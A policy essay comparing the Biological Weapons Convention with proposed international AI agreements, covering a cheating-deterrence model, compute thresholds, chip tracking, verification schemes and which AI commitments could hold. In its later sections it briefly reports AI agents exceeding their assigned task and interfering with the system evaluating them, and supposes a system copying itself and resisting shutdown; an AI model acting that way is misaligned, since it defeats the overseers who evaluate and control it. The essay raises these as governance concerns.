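The left side is the expected punishment for cheating. On the right, (1 − q)G measures *temptation*, the appeal of getting ahead of a rival that keeps its word. q(S − D) measures *fear*, which depends on how much worse it is to face a cheating rival without the weapon than with it. In this version, a cheat keeps G even if it is caught later, as it would if it had already won a lasting advantage.

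The three cases below differ only in their stakes. In each, suppose the chance of being caught is 0.3 and the penalty is 20, so the expected penalty, pF, is 6.

| | G | S | D | What pF must at least equal | Result when pF is 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low stakes | 5 | 10 | 8 | 5 − 3q | Holds whatever the state believes about its rival |
| Strong temptation | 50 | 60 | 20 | 50 − 10q | Fails whatever it believes |
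| Strong fear | 5 | 60 | 20 | 5 + 35q | Holds only while q is below about 3% |

In the low-stakes case, a 30% chance of detection is enough for an agreement to hold. Even a state that felt sure its rival was cheating would do better to comply. The United States was in roughly this position in 1972.

In the second case, a state that thinks its rival has a 10% chance of cheating needs an expected punishment of at least 49 to be deterred. The full penalty is only 20, so the state would cheat even if it were certain to be caught. More inspectors would not help unless they arrived before the state had gained from cheating, or other states would impose a much larger penalty.

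In the third case, neither state wants to cheat if it fully trusts its rival, because the gain of 5 is smaller than the expected punishment of 6. But being the only one without the weapon would be so harmful that even slight suspicion changes the decision. At a q of 5%, the right side rises to 6.75, which exceeds the expected punishment, so the state cheats. If its rival anticipates this, the rival has reason to cheat too, and the treaty collapses even though both governments sincerely wanted it.

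### Temptation and fear need different remedies

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, makes a similar distinction in a note. When verification is weak, states have less reason to expect punishment and more reason to cheat before others do. A state tempted to cheat and a state afraid that others will cheat may build the same laboratory, so an outside observer may not be able to tell their motives apart. Both motives were probably present in the Soviet programme.

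Better information can make a treaty much less vulnerable to fear of cheating. If the chance of being caught rose from 0.3 to 1 in the third case, the treaty would survive until a state thought its rival was 43% likely to be cheating. Inspections could also lower that estimate directly, as Alibek's American tour lowered his. Panda notes that uncertainty about an adversary's capabilities encourages governments to plan for the worst, which in the model means acting as though q were high.

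Reassurance does not reduce the temptation to cheat and may increase it. A state's expected gain from cheating is largest when it is certain that its rival is complying, because it would then have the whole advantage to itself. Declarations and friendly visits can calm a nervous government, but they also show an ambitious one that it has no competitor.

### What would change the result?

**Early detection.** Suppose a state in the second case is sure its rival is complying, and would lose the gain G as well as suffer the penalty if it were caught in time. It then complies when 20p ≥ 50(1 − p), which means the chance p of being caught in time must be at least 71%. That is demanding but possible, whereas even certain detection would not work if it came late. This is also why Coe and Vaynman conclude that sufficiently good monitoring can always support a deal if it reveals no other secrets.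 In their model, the monitoring state learns of cheating almost at once and can respond as quickly as it would have without a treaty.

Discovery has to lead to action, however. Downs and colleagues report that Chayes and Chayes expected a high chance of discovery to deter violations even without sanctions, because a secret programme is worth less once others know about it. In response, Downs and colleagues cite the strategist Fred Iklé's article "After Detection—What?" and argue that openness matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes. If other states argue for two years about what a satellite photograph shows, the cheating state may have completed its programme by then.

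An agreement can hold if governments replace a rule that is hard to check with one that is easier to check. From 1954 to 1978, governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, and some discharges were thirty times the legal limit. They then required tankers to install separate tanks for ballast water. Officials in port could see whether a ship had the tanks and could detain it if it did not, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. The new rule raised both the chance of detection (p) and the penalty (F), and compliance became almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive.

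A state can also hedge against cheating by its rival. Vaccines, stronger defences or another means of retaliation reduce S, the loss a state suffers if it complies while its rival cheats. In the third case, if S falls from 60 to 25 while D stays at 20, the right side is 5 at every value of q, and the treaty holds even between states that deeply distrust each other. If the same protection also reduces D, as vaccines probably would, S has to fall further, because fear depends on the gap between the two. A hedge may also reduce temptation, since a state gains less by attacking a well-protected rival.

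But hedges can frighten the other side, because defensive research can look like weapons work. If a rival mistakes a hedge for cheating, the rival's own q rises. A stock of masks is therefore a better hedge than a secret laboratory that studies how an attack might work.

When states deal with each other only once, a cheat faces only the immediate penalty. States that expect to deal with one another for decades can also threaten to stop cooperating. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, writes that a repeated version of this kind of game has dominated research on international institutions since the mid-1980s. In that research, institutions help by supplying the information about compliance that states need to reward and punish one another.

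Suppose the treaty is worth 2 a year to each state, and a state caught cheating loses that benefit permanently. At a discount rate of 5%, those future benefits are worth 40 today, so the penalty rises from 20 to 60. With p still at 0.3, the treaty in the third case now holds until q reaches about 37%. In the second case, with q at 10%, it holds if the chance of being caught is at least 82%.

This works only if the victims are able and willing to carry out the threat. A government that gains a decisive advantage by cheating need not worry about losing its rivals' cooperation. In a treaty with many members, ending cooperation also hurts those that complied, and nobody would punish a violation of the BWC by bringing back biological weapons. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organisation, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations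 because it wants to protect the arms control process. The institute is sceptical of arms control in general, but the private protests to Moscow and Pretoria fit its description. A government planning to cheat may therefore expect a much smaller F than the treaty's supporters imagine.

### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out false accusations, which have been common in the BWC's history. Suppose a complying state has a 10% chance of being wrongly punished. Cheating then raises its risk of punishment only from 10% to 30%, so the deterrent shrinks from 6 to 4. In the low-stakes case, a state that trusted its rival would now cheat, because it could gain 5. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their general results, but that a higher rate makes any deal harder to sustain. False alarms are a serious problem in biology, where the American trial inspections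 of the 1990s left inspectors less sure that legal sites were legal.

The model also leaves out any taboo against cheating. If officials would feel ashamed to cheat even if nobody found out, that shame is a loss they suffer every time they cheat, so it is added to pF on the left side of the condition. With a loss of 10, the treaty would hold in the third case until q reached about 31%. The second case would need a loss of 43 when q is 10%. A taboo can therefore make up for weak detection when the temptation is moderate, but it would have to be extremely strong to stop a state from seizing a decisive advantage.

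The model makes other simplifications that matter. A real treaty may have almost 200 members, and a state has to estimate the chance that at least one dangerous rival is cheating. If ten rivals each had an independent 3% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one was cheating would be about 26%. Cheating also varies in degree, as the overweight warships showed. And a cheat in the model faces the same penalty whether or not its accuser is also cheating, though a guilty accuser might prefer to stay quiet.

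The model's largest simplification is to treat each state as a single person who weighs costs and benefits. In the Soviet case, G was large for the people who ran the programme but small for their country. The model also begins after both governments have signed, so it leaves out how domestic politics affects whether states agree at all. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible.

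## How far does advanced AI resemble biological weapons?

The United States could accept the BWC without inspections because it expected to lose little if others cheated. In the two-state model, an agreement with such low stakes holds even when cheating is hard to detect, but one that forbids a decisive advantage does not. Whether an AI agreement could work without reliable checks therefore depends on how closely AI resembles biological weapons in the respects that mattered for the BWC.

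Developers *train* an AI model by using thousands of specialised chips to process an enormous quantity of data for weeks or months. This produces the model's *weights*, a file of numbers that determines how it behaves. Running the finished model is called *inference*. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. Proposals to limit advanced AI therefore mostly target training.

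| Feature | Biological weapons | Advanced AI | Effect on an agreement without reliable checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value to the holder | Low for states with nuclear weapons | High, for the economy as well as the military | Much harder |
| Defining the ban | By purpose, in words that still apply | Usually by computing power, in numbers that go out of date | Harder |
| Mixture with civilian industry | Same equipment, different product | Often the same product | Harder |
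| Visible inputs | Few | Chips, electricity and large buildings | Easier for large projects |
| Speed from violation to advantage | Years in the known cases | Possibly months | Harder |
| Existing stigma | Strong and old | Very little | Harder |
| Private firms | Mostly bystanders to weapons work | Build the most advanced systems | Mixed |
| Deterrent | Nuclear weapons | Resuming development, if there is time | Harder |

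### What AI is worth to a state

AI has no obvious substitute, and it is useful for far more than war. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that no country will be a great power without leading AI of its own. They note that in April 2026 the American company Anthropic disclosed a model that had found thousands of unknown security flaws across every major operating system and web browser. In November 2025, Anthropic had reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group used one of its products to carry out 80–90% of an espionage campaign against about 30 targets. Only about four intrusions succeeded, but an intelligence agency would still not want to give up such a tool.

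Harack, Trager and colleagues review past efforts to govern military aircraft and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the University of Oxford. They write that, on a pessimistic reading, governments have never placed significant limits on an important military technology that had no substitute. The warship treaty of 1922 is a partial exception, but navies could check compliance by counting one another's battleships.

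AI would be worth less to governments that feared losing control of it, much as anthrax is worth less to a general if it may drift back over his own troops. But a system slightly less capable than a dangerous one would still be extremely valuable, and nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. Officials would lose interest in the technology only if they believed the danger was likely and close.

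### Drawing the line

NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) calls the BWC's general purpose criterion resilient and future-proof, but identifies the difficulty of proving malicious intent as the treaty's critical weakness. A test of purpose would suit some AI rules, such as a ban on using AI to design pathogens, but not a rule meant to stop companies from building uncontrollable systems, because a company could build one while pursuing an entirely peaceful purpose.

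Several proposals therefore prohibit training AI with more than a fixed amount of computation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name such a limit. The strictest limit is 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and the two loosest are 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. In an August 2026 article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, James Lewis contrasts AI with missiles, which exporting countries control by range and payload. He thinks nobody yet understands AI well enough to choose thresholds that would last.

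More efficient algorithms make these limits less effective over time. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. After two years, training it in the same time would take about 11,000 chips at the slower rate and 28 at the faster rate. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would subject more companies and universities to it.

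Developers can also get better results from a finished model by using more computation each time it runs. The model can reason at length before answering, or produce a hundred answers from which a program selects the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a model trained below a limit of 10²⁵ operations can match the leading models in this way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes two other ways around a limit. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or adapt an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the computation used to train it originally.

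Barnett notes that if a model becomes dangerous only when it runs inference on a great many chips, it will need a large cluster, which the authorities may already be monitoring. Even so, a state could comply fully with a training limit and still acquire the ability that the limit was supposed to prevent. The BWC does not have this problem, because it bans growing anthrax for a bomb however efficiently someone does it.

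AI is also more closely mixed with civilian industry than biological weapons are. Lewis recalls that early efforts to control biological weapons even considered restricting breweries. The BWC left breweries and vaccine plants alone, since a company can make beer or vaccine without making a weapon. A commercial AI model, however, may itself be dangerous. Dodge and Hochberg describe one model that writes a legal brief, drafts a fraudulent email campaign and helps design a protein on the same day, with no change that an inspector could see. A ban on the most capable models would therefore take valuable products away from companies and their customers, which would give a government under economic pressure a strong non-military reason to cheat.

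### Chips, power and buildings

The most helpful difference between AI and biology is that advanced AI depends on hardware from very few companies. A state that wants biological weapons can buy fermenters from many suppliers and start from a small culture. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features, and three companies make the memory the processors need. UN inspectors made their breakthrough in Iraq by asking suppliers how much growth medium they had sold. Chip sales leave similar records, and inspectors would have far fewer sellers to ask.

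The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Those chips presumably have many owners, but a million is at least ten times the number Barnett says is needed to train a leading model.

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity and give off so much heat. Koopmanschap and Barten measure data centres' size in equivalents of the H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia.

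| Size in H100-equivalents | What an observer could see |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 | A steady load of about 10 megawatts and large water-cooled chillers; satellites can usually find it |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled equipment that is hard to tell from an ordinary building's |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with no noticeable external cooling |

The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for analysts to examine one by one, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. Only one study, which used public images, supports the claim that satellites can find a site of 10,000 chips. Intelligence agencies may be better at finding such sites, but a government could also make them harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

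For very large training runs, an AI agreement without inspections would initially have a better chance of detecting violations than the BWC has ever had. That advantage would shrink as algorithms improved. In the earlier example, a satellite would probably detect the 11,000-chip cluster but would certainly miss the 28-chip cluster.

### From violation to advantage

Iraq needed more than five years to go from reviving its biological programme to filling bombs. A secret AI project might produce results much faster. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. At the start, the follower gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. Fewer ideas spread as the gap closes, so the follower would have to cheat for 12 months to reach the point where the leader stopped.

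However, the world's stock of chips keeps growing during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so the later a country starts cheating, the faster it moves. By the end of the second year, it could catch up in 5.74 months, leaving its rival half as long to notice and respond. As that time shrinks, the two countries have to pay for closer monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worth starting.

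These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not predictions. Gan took several of the inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed others. The shrinking window also depends on growth in computing power, which an agreement could slow by limiting chip production. But AI still differs from biology in how quickly a state could resume work. A state that gives up biological weapons loses its skilled teams and would need years to rebuild them, while a state that pauses AI training may be able to restart faster with each year of the pause.

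A violation would also be hard to undo. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable disk, and Barnett thinks it could be impossible to prove to another country that every copy is gone. One vial of anthrax left in a laboratory freezer can likewise seed a new stockpile. But a copied model is easier to use, since running it takes only a few chips, while anyone with the vial still has to grow, dry and spread the bacteria. Daley therefore insists on detecting a forbidden training run while it is under way, arguing that discovering it after someone has trained and copied the model is too late to serve as a warning.

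### Could AI acquire a taboo?

Governments promote their work on AI openly, whereas they keep biological weapons secret. In January 2025 President Trump announced a $500 billion plan for AI data centres, and a month later Vice-President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. China has offered to host a world organisation for AI cooperation. An AI agreement therefore could not rely on the shame that makes governments deny having biological weapons.

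A ban might create some of that shame. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects that if countries made certain AI research a crime, the research would carry a serious social stigma and investors would leave the field. He guesses informally that effort on the most advanced systems would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. The estimate also includes the effects of prison sentences and lost funding, so stigma could account for only a small part of the drop.

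Revulsion at biological weapons came long before the laws against them, whereas hundreds of millions of people already use AI at work or at home, and many of them like it. It is also hard to feel disgust at a training run of 10²⁵ operations but not at a run half that size, particularly when both take place in the same building.

A taboo is more likely to form around narrower acts. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) notes that Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans, not machines, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Most people can picture a machine launching a nuclear war, few would defend it, and no industry depends on it, so a government caught breaking that promise would probably face disgrace. A taboo on deliberately releasing an AI system that copies itself and resists shutdown might form for similar reasons. Neither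 taboo would stop a government from developing a more powerful model in secret.

A taboo depends on people who refuse to take part or who report those who do. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, and two of its scientists eventually told the West about it. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers worldwide could help advance the most capable AI, a small enough group for professional norms to matter. But AI companies are trying to automate this work. If they succeed, a secret project will need fewer people, so there will be fewer who could refuse to work on it or report it.

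### Private firms and the threat of retaliation

Governments ran the weapons programmes that broke the BWC, and drug companies mattered mainly because inspectors might have visited them. In AI, private companies build the most advanced systems, so a government can comply with an agreement only if it controls those companies. Daley expects that laboratories, cloud providers and chip makers would carry out much of the work, each with its own secrets and incentives. Barnett lists the political influence of AI companies among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain the technology. The US government still has considerable power over these companies. Dodge and Hochberg report that in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its newest models from public release after the Commerce Department sent it a vaguely worded letter about export controls.

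Companies can also make cheating easier to discover, because they advertise their products and their employees change jobs and talk. Scher suggests paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But this openness exposes some countries more than others. A violation by an American company, for example, would probably become public sooner than one by a Chinese military laboratory.

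The BWC's members could rely on nuclear weapons or conventional forces to answer a biological attack. A threat of nuclear war over a secret AI training run would be hard to believe, and dangerous if believed. The more natural threat is to resume AI development. In Gan's model, a government that discovers cheating in time restarts its own programme, because regaining its position is worth the extra cost and risk. This is more credible than anything the BWC offered, since the United States was not going to punish the Soviet Union by rebuilding its own biological weapons. But the threat loses its force once the cheating state has a long lead. Vaccines and masks can reduce the damage from a biological attack, but Dodge and Hochberg think the best counter to a sophisticated AI system is a better one, which a state that kept the agreement would not have.

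### How much could governments verify?

The comparison so far assumes that an AI agreement would have to work without reliable verification. Harack and colleagues tested that assumption under deliberately pessimistic conditions, in which developers could spread a training run over many small data centres, algorithms would improve quickly, and a treaty might have to cover even the secret work of armies and intelligence agencies. They found that whether governments could verify an agreement depends heavily on what it regulates.

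| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pool resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Share chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

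In their scheme for data centres, inspectors from both sides first examine the hardware and then monitor it for tampering. As the chips work, the hardware produces *cryptographic commitments*, short strings of characters calculated from the code and data in use. A commitment does not reveal the data, but it would no longer match them if the operator altered them afterwards. The operator later sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and jointly guard. Computers there check that the data match the commitments, run the other side's tests and release only the results. A government could learn whether its rival had broken the rules without seeing the rival's model.

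Some chips already have security features that could produce the commitments. Another approach is to install simple recording devices on the network. Harack and colleagues think these might take only several months of focused work to design and deploy. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops this approach, proposing to record everything that passes between a cluster and the outside world so that neither side has to trust the other's chips.

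AI weapons are much harder to inspect than data centres, which stay in one place. Armies move their drones and keep their locations secret, and a software update could change how a drone behaves the day after an inspection. No army is likely to let a rival examine the code that chooses its targets.

All this is still mostly theoretical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) found that most of the specific techniques were not yet mature, and Harack and colleagues say their forecast depends on governments deciding to pay for the work. An agreement to limit training that took effect now would start without verification, even if verification might be possible in 2031.

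The scheme also covers only the data centres that governments declare. The BWC protocol had the same weakness, and the newer AI studies discuss it repeatedly. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitoring known chips and tracking new ones would remain feasible as limits were lowered, but that finding hidden chips would not. The network recorders do not cover undeclared chips.

Research is harder still to monitor. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the new techniques behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could find every cluster that small. Proving that an idea works at full scale takes many more chips, which gives investigators another chance to catch the researchers. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways of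 exposing secret projects. The West learned about the Soviet programme that way, 14 years after the BWC came into force.

The premise that AI is unverifiable is too broad. Governments could probably learn to check large training runs in declared data centres, but they have little prospect of checking small-scale research or military software. In biology, by contrast, the US government concluded that it could not verify compliance even at declared sites.

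### Does better monitoring mean better spying?

Daley accepts that governments could monitor training but doubts that they would tolerate the consequences. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size. Even reports confirming only that each run followed the rules could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of when chips are available or out of service could reveal how reliable a country's computing base is. An analyst could combine these records with satellite images, job advertisements and power consumption, and better AI would make the analyst more effective. A government would also have to worry about what its rival might learn from the same records ten years later.

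He argues that this can set off a cycle. A government that fears spying shares less data, which makes its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use this doubt to demand closer inspection, which makes the first government more afraid of spying. Better monitoring technology can therefore leave the two sides further from agreement.

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic. They think an inspector walking through a data centre would notice little except the layout and equipment, which the inspector is there to check. They also say that earlier writers who thought AI verification politically impossible had not considered cryptographic methods. Daley replies that these methods limit what an official report reveals but not what a rival can infer by combining the report with other information. He cites recent work that measured and reduced such leaks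 in six narrow tasks, but says nobody has shown that it would work for a whole agreement against a determined state.

Daley's argument is strongest for data centres that mix commercial and military work. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep the two apart, which would help if they did it before building. Daley does not estimate how much damage the leaks would do, and governments may disagree about that, as the United States and its European allies did over the BWC protocol's visits. Rivals can already photograph data centres and read job advertisements, which reveal some of the information he fears losing.

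### What writers on AI take from the treaty

The lesson most often drawn from the BWC is that a treaty needs inspectors. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared the BWC with four other arrangements, covering nuclear energy, strategic missiles, chemical weapons and exports, and concluded that verification is essential and that its absence had undermined the BWC. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise mentions the BWC as a treaty without formal verification that states have "notoriously violated".

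The cases that Wasil and colleagues describe only partly support this conclusion. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and inspectors confirmed the violation afterwards. Syria used chemical weapons while it belonged to a treaty with inspectors. Russia stopped admitting American missile inspectors in 2022. These examples suggest that inspectors help to establish facts once suspicion exists but cannot force a state to comply. Wasil and colleagues argue more convincingly that, because of AI's strategic value, governments will probably demand more assurance than the BWC gave them.

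Others cite the BWC as a success. A 2025 campaign for international "red lines", limits that governments would forbid AI systems to cross, presented it as proof that hostile powers can cooperate even at the height of a cold war. One reader objected that the Soviet Union had expanded its weapons programme straight after signing. The organisers replied that they knew this and had therefore called for verification and enforcement in their text, and that an AI inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would help a great deal. The BWC does prove that rivals can sign a treaty. But signing was easy for Washington because it had already given up the weapons, and the organisers were describing a treaty closer to the chemical or nuclear ones than to the BWC.

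*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that no party has withdrawn from the BWC. This is weak evidence that states would stay in an AI agreement, because BWC membership demands so little of them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) attributes the BWC's verification problems to the number of public and private bodies involved, the spread of research skills and the dual use of the technology. It predicts that military AI will be even harder to verify, partly because software is intangible and supply chains are complex. This is convincing for the software in weapons, but the supply chain makes large training runs easier to verify, because so few companies can make the chips.

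Yang compares AI to a disease instead of a weapon. He argues that a hotline between two capitals suits nuclear arsenals, which a few states keep in known places, but not a technology that spreads as easily as AI. On one marketplace where developers choose among AI models, Chinese models went from a small minority of the traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could still cover the largest training runs, but it would do little about models that anyone can already download.

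In his CEPA article, Lewis thinks that all such agreements are premature. Governments would first have to see the same danger and agree to act on it, as they did after the Cuban missile crisis. He sees no sign of that in China or Russia. He adds that "AI is not a weapon" and would prefer to amend existing treaties such as the BWC. A month later, the United States and China did agree to a formal dialogue on AI. The United States also proposed a channel for reporting serious incidents, but Yang describes it as little more than an open line between the US treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier.

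Part of Lewis's case is inconsistent with the history of the BWC, which the United States signed without any crisis to prompt it. His proposal to amend the treaty would also add less than he suggests, since the general purpose criterion already bans a biological weapon that someone designs with AI. The amendment would not address the danger of losing control of an AI system unrelated to biology. Waiting is also risky. Barnett classes better algorithms as almost impossible to reverse, so a government that postpones an agreement until it understands the risk may find that too many people can build the system it wants to ban. But Lewis is right that an agreement needs a shared interest, which better monitoring cannot create.

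Dodge and Hochberg oppose any agreement because they expect China to cheat. They argue that American companies would obey the rules because courts would enforce them, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own organisations did not. They cite China's record on trade agreements, Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations during the Cold War. They consider verification almost impossible against such an adversary. Instead of an agreement, they want the United States to deny China chips and chip-making equipment.

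Dodge and Hochberg's two main claims are hard to reconcile. If the United States can control chips well enough to hold China back, inspectors should be able to count many of the same chips. Dodge and Hochberg admit that current controls leak. They cite a case in which Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that contained restricted chips, and Chinese organisations that sought to rent such chips through cloud services. Such leaks weaken export controls as much as they would weaken an agreement. According to a note to the article, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section in which most of this evidence appears, but much of the evidence comes from news reports and company statements that readers can check.

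The claim that American institutions rule out cheating is also too strong, since the CIA secretly kept a small stock of toxins after a president had ordered their destruction. But Dodge and Hochberg are right that journalists, courts and company employees would probably expose an American violation, and that China has much weaker equivalents of all three. Inspections could partly correct this imbalance, so the argument is strongest against an agreement without them.

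## Which AI commitments could work without reliable verification, and which would invite cheating?

It makes sense to sort AI promises by how much a state would gain from breaking them, because the BWC held for countries with little use for biological weapons and failed where powerful officials wanted them. A state gives up nothing it wants by promising to keep its own AI systems under control, but promising to stop training more powerful models means giving up what its leaders may consider the most valuable technology of the century.

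Early discovery of a violation takes away much of what the cheater hoped to gain. If the damage can be repaired, honest states also have less reason to fear that a rival is cheating.

| Commitment | Who would gain by cheating | How it might come to light | Could anyone undo the harm? | Prospects without reliable checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep AI systems under human control | Nobody on purpose, but developers save time by skipping precautions | An accident, a leak or an employee | Perhaps not | Good for the aim, poor for the precautions |
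| Stop AI from helping to make biological weapons | Few states, some private groups | Companies' records of misuse, or an outbreak | No, if a disease spreads | Fairly good |
| Leave nuclear decisions to humans | Possibly a state that fears a surprise attack | A defector or an accident | No | Fairly good |
| Keep humans involved in other military decisions | Any army that could fight faster without them | Intelligence, or evidence left after an attack | Partly | Poor in wartime |
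| Share warnings and incident reports | A government hiding a weakness or a secret project | Other countries notice the effects | Often | Good, but the promise limits little |
| Cap or pause work on the most capable models | Any country near the front | Chips and power use for large projects, staff for small ones | Hardly, once someone has copied the model | Bad |

### Keeping AI under human control

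No government wants a system that it cannot switch off. Most of the short forecasts that Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) gave in *AI Safety* before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that September expected little, but Emily Otto was more hopeful on this subject. She argued that either country would try frantically to stop a self-improving AI that had followed imprecise instructions to a catastrophic result. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) adds in *The AI arms race has a new front* that the Chinese Communist Party has little incentive to let autonomous machines run out of control if they threaten its grip on power. A policy framework Beijing released in September 2026 added loss of control to its list of AI risks.

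People lose control of a system by neglecting precautions, and precautions take time. Otto wants to bar American laboratories from fully automating their research and to disconnect the networks that train and test advanced AI from the outside world. A laboratory that ignored both rules would probably move faster than one that obeyed them. A promise only to keep control of AI will therefore hold without verification but change little. If the promise also includes specific precautions, it will change more, but some developers will be tempted to break it.

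An accident may expose careless practice, much as the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk exposed a military laboratory. In a recent incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, AI agents went beyond their assigned task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. The incident became public, but only after the agents had misbehaved. If a more capable system copied itself across the internet, people might be unable to remove it.

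Some developers already take precautions that no treaty requires. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that developers had published a safety report for only 3.6%. Leading Chinese companies have since begun to do more. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside evaluations of severe risks, and DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Customers and domestic regulators can evidently produce some openness without a treaty. But these reports cover released models, and a company may be running a more dangerous one privately.

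### AI and biological weapons

The BWC already forbids states from using AI to make biological weapons. A new commitment could also require states to make AI companies block requests from anyone else seeking help to build one. Most governments would benefit from keeping that promise, since they have little use for the weapons themselves and terrorists could use them against anyone. The temptation to cheat is mostly commercial, because safeguards cost money and sometimes obstruct honest biologists, so a company with looser rules might win customers.

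Companies can detect some misuse because they keep records of what people ask their models. Nathan Paxton writes in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) that Anthropic that September documented, for the first time, incidents that could support weapons development, and that Google reported a user who had tried to create a guide to making a bioweapon. Anthropic judged intent from technical signs, such as whether the work involved a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, and from social ones, such as whether the user was hiding an identity or location. In one case its model Claude supplied information because the research was explicitly about attenuation (weakening a microbe). The BWC's test of purpose is as hard to apply to a conversation with an AI model as to a fermenter. When someone runs a downloaded model on a private computer, the company that made it has no record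 of the conversation.

A secret military programme that used AI would be about as hard to find as one that did not, so against governments the new promise would be no stronger than the BWC. The promise might still reduce suspicion. Paxton draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who found that distrust in one area of a rivalry spreads to others. Paxton warns that if the United States tries to keep a commanding lead in AI and shut China out, Chinese leaders may also revise their view of what Americans intend to do with biology. The Soviet case gives some reason to doubt that a promise alone would help much, since Soviet officials who wanted a weapons programme readily disbelieved Nixon's promise.

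### Humans in military decisions

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes*, China had resisted saying so publicly until then. The month before, the Biden administration had forbidden using AI to bypass its own launch procedures. The United States was therefore asking a rival to match a policy it had already adopted, as it had with the BWC in 1972.

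Few leaders would want to give this decision to a machine. A government might do so if it feared that a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could order a response. But an automatic response deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, so such a government would have a reason to break the promise openly.

A state is more likely to break the promise gradually and without quite intending to. Erica Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the United States and China are both building AI into their military decision-making, which creates risks even if neither hands over full control of nuclear weapons. A commander with four minutes to accept or reject a computer's warning of incoming missiles is only formally in charge. Foreign governments would have almost no chance of detecting this, and a mistake could start a nuclear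 war. The promise depends almost entirely on the fact that neither government wants to break it.

The broader promise of November 2026 is much less clear. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC what they had agreed. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence he said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". These are different rules. A ship's gun that fires by itself at an incoming missile would break the first, but probably not the second.

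It is unclear from the leaders' public accounts which rule they meant. Thorbecke quotes the one line on AI in China's official account, which called for keeping the technology "always under human control" and did not mention the armed forces. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that by late November neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Thorbecke called it "the lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation.

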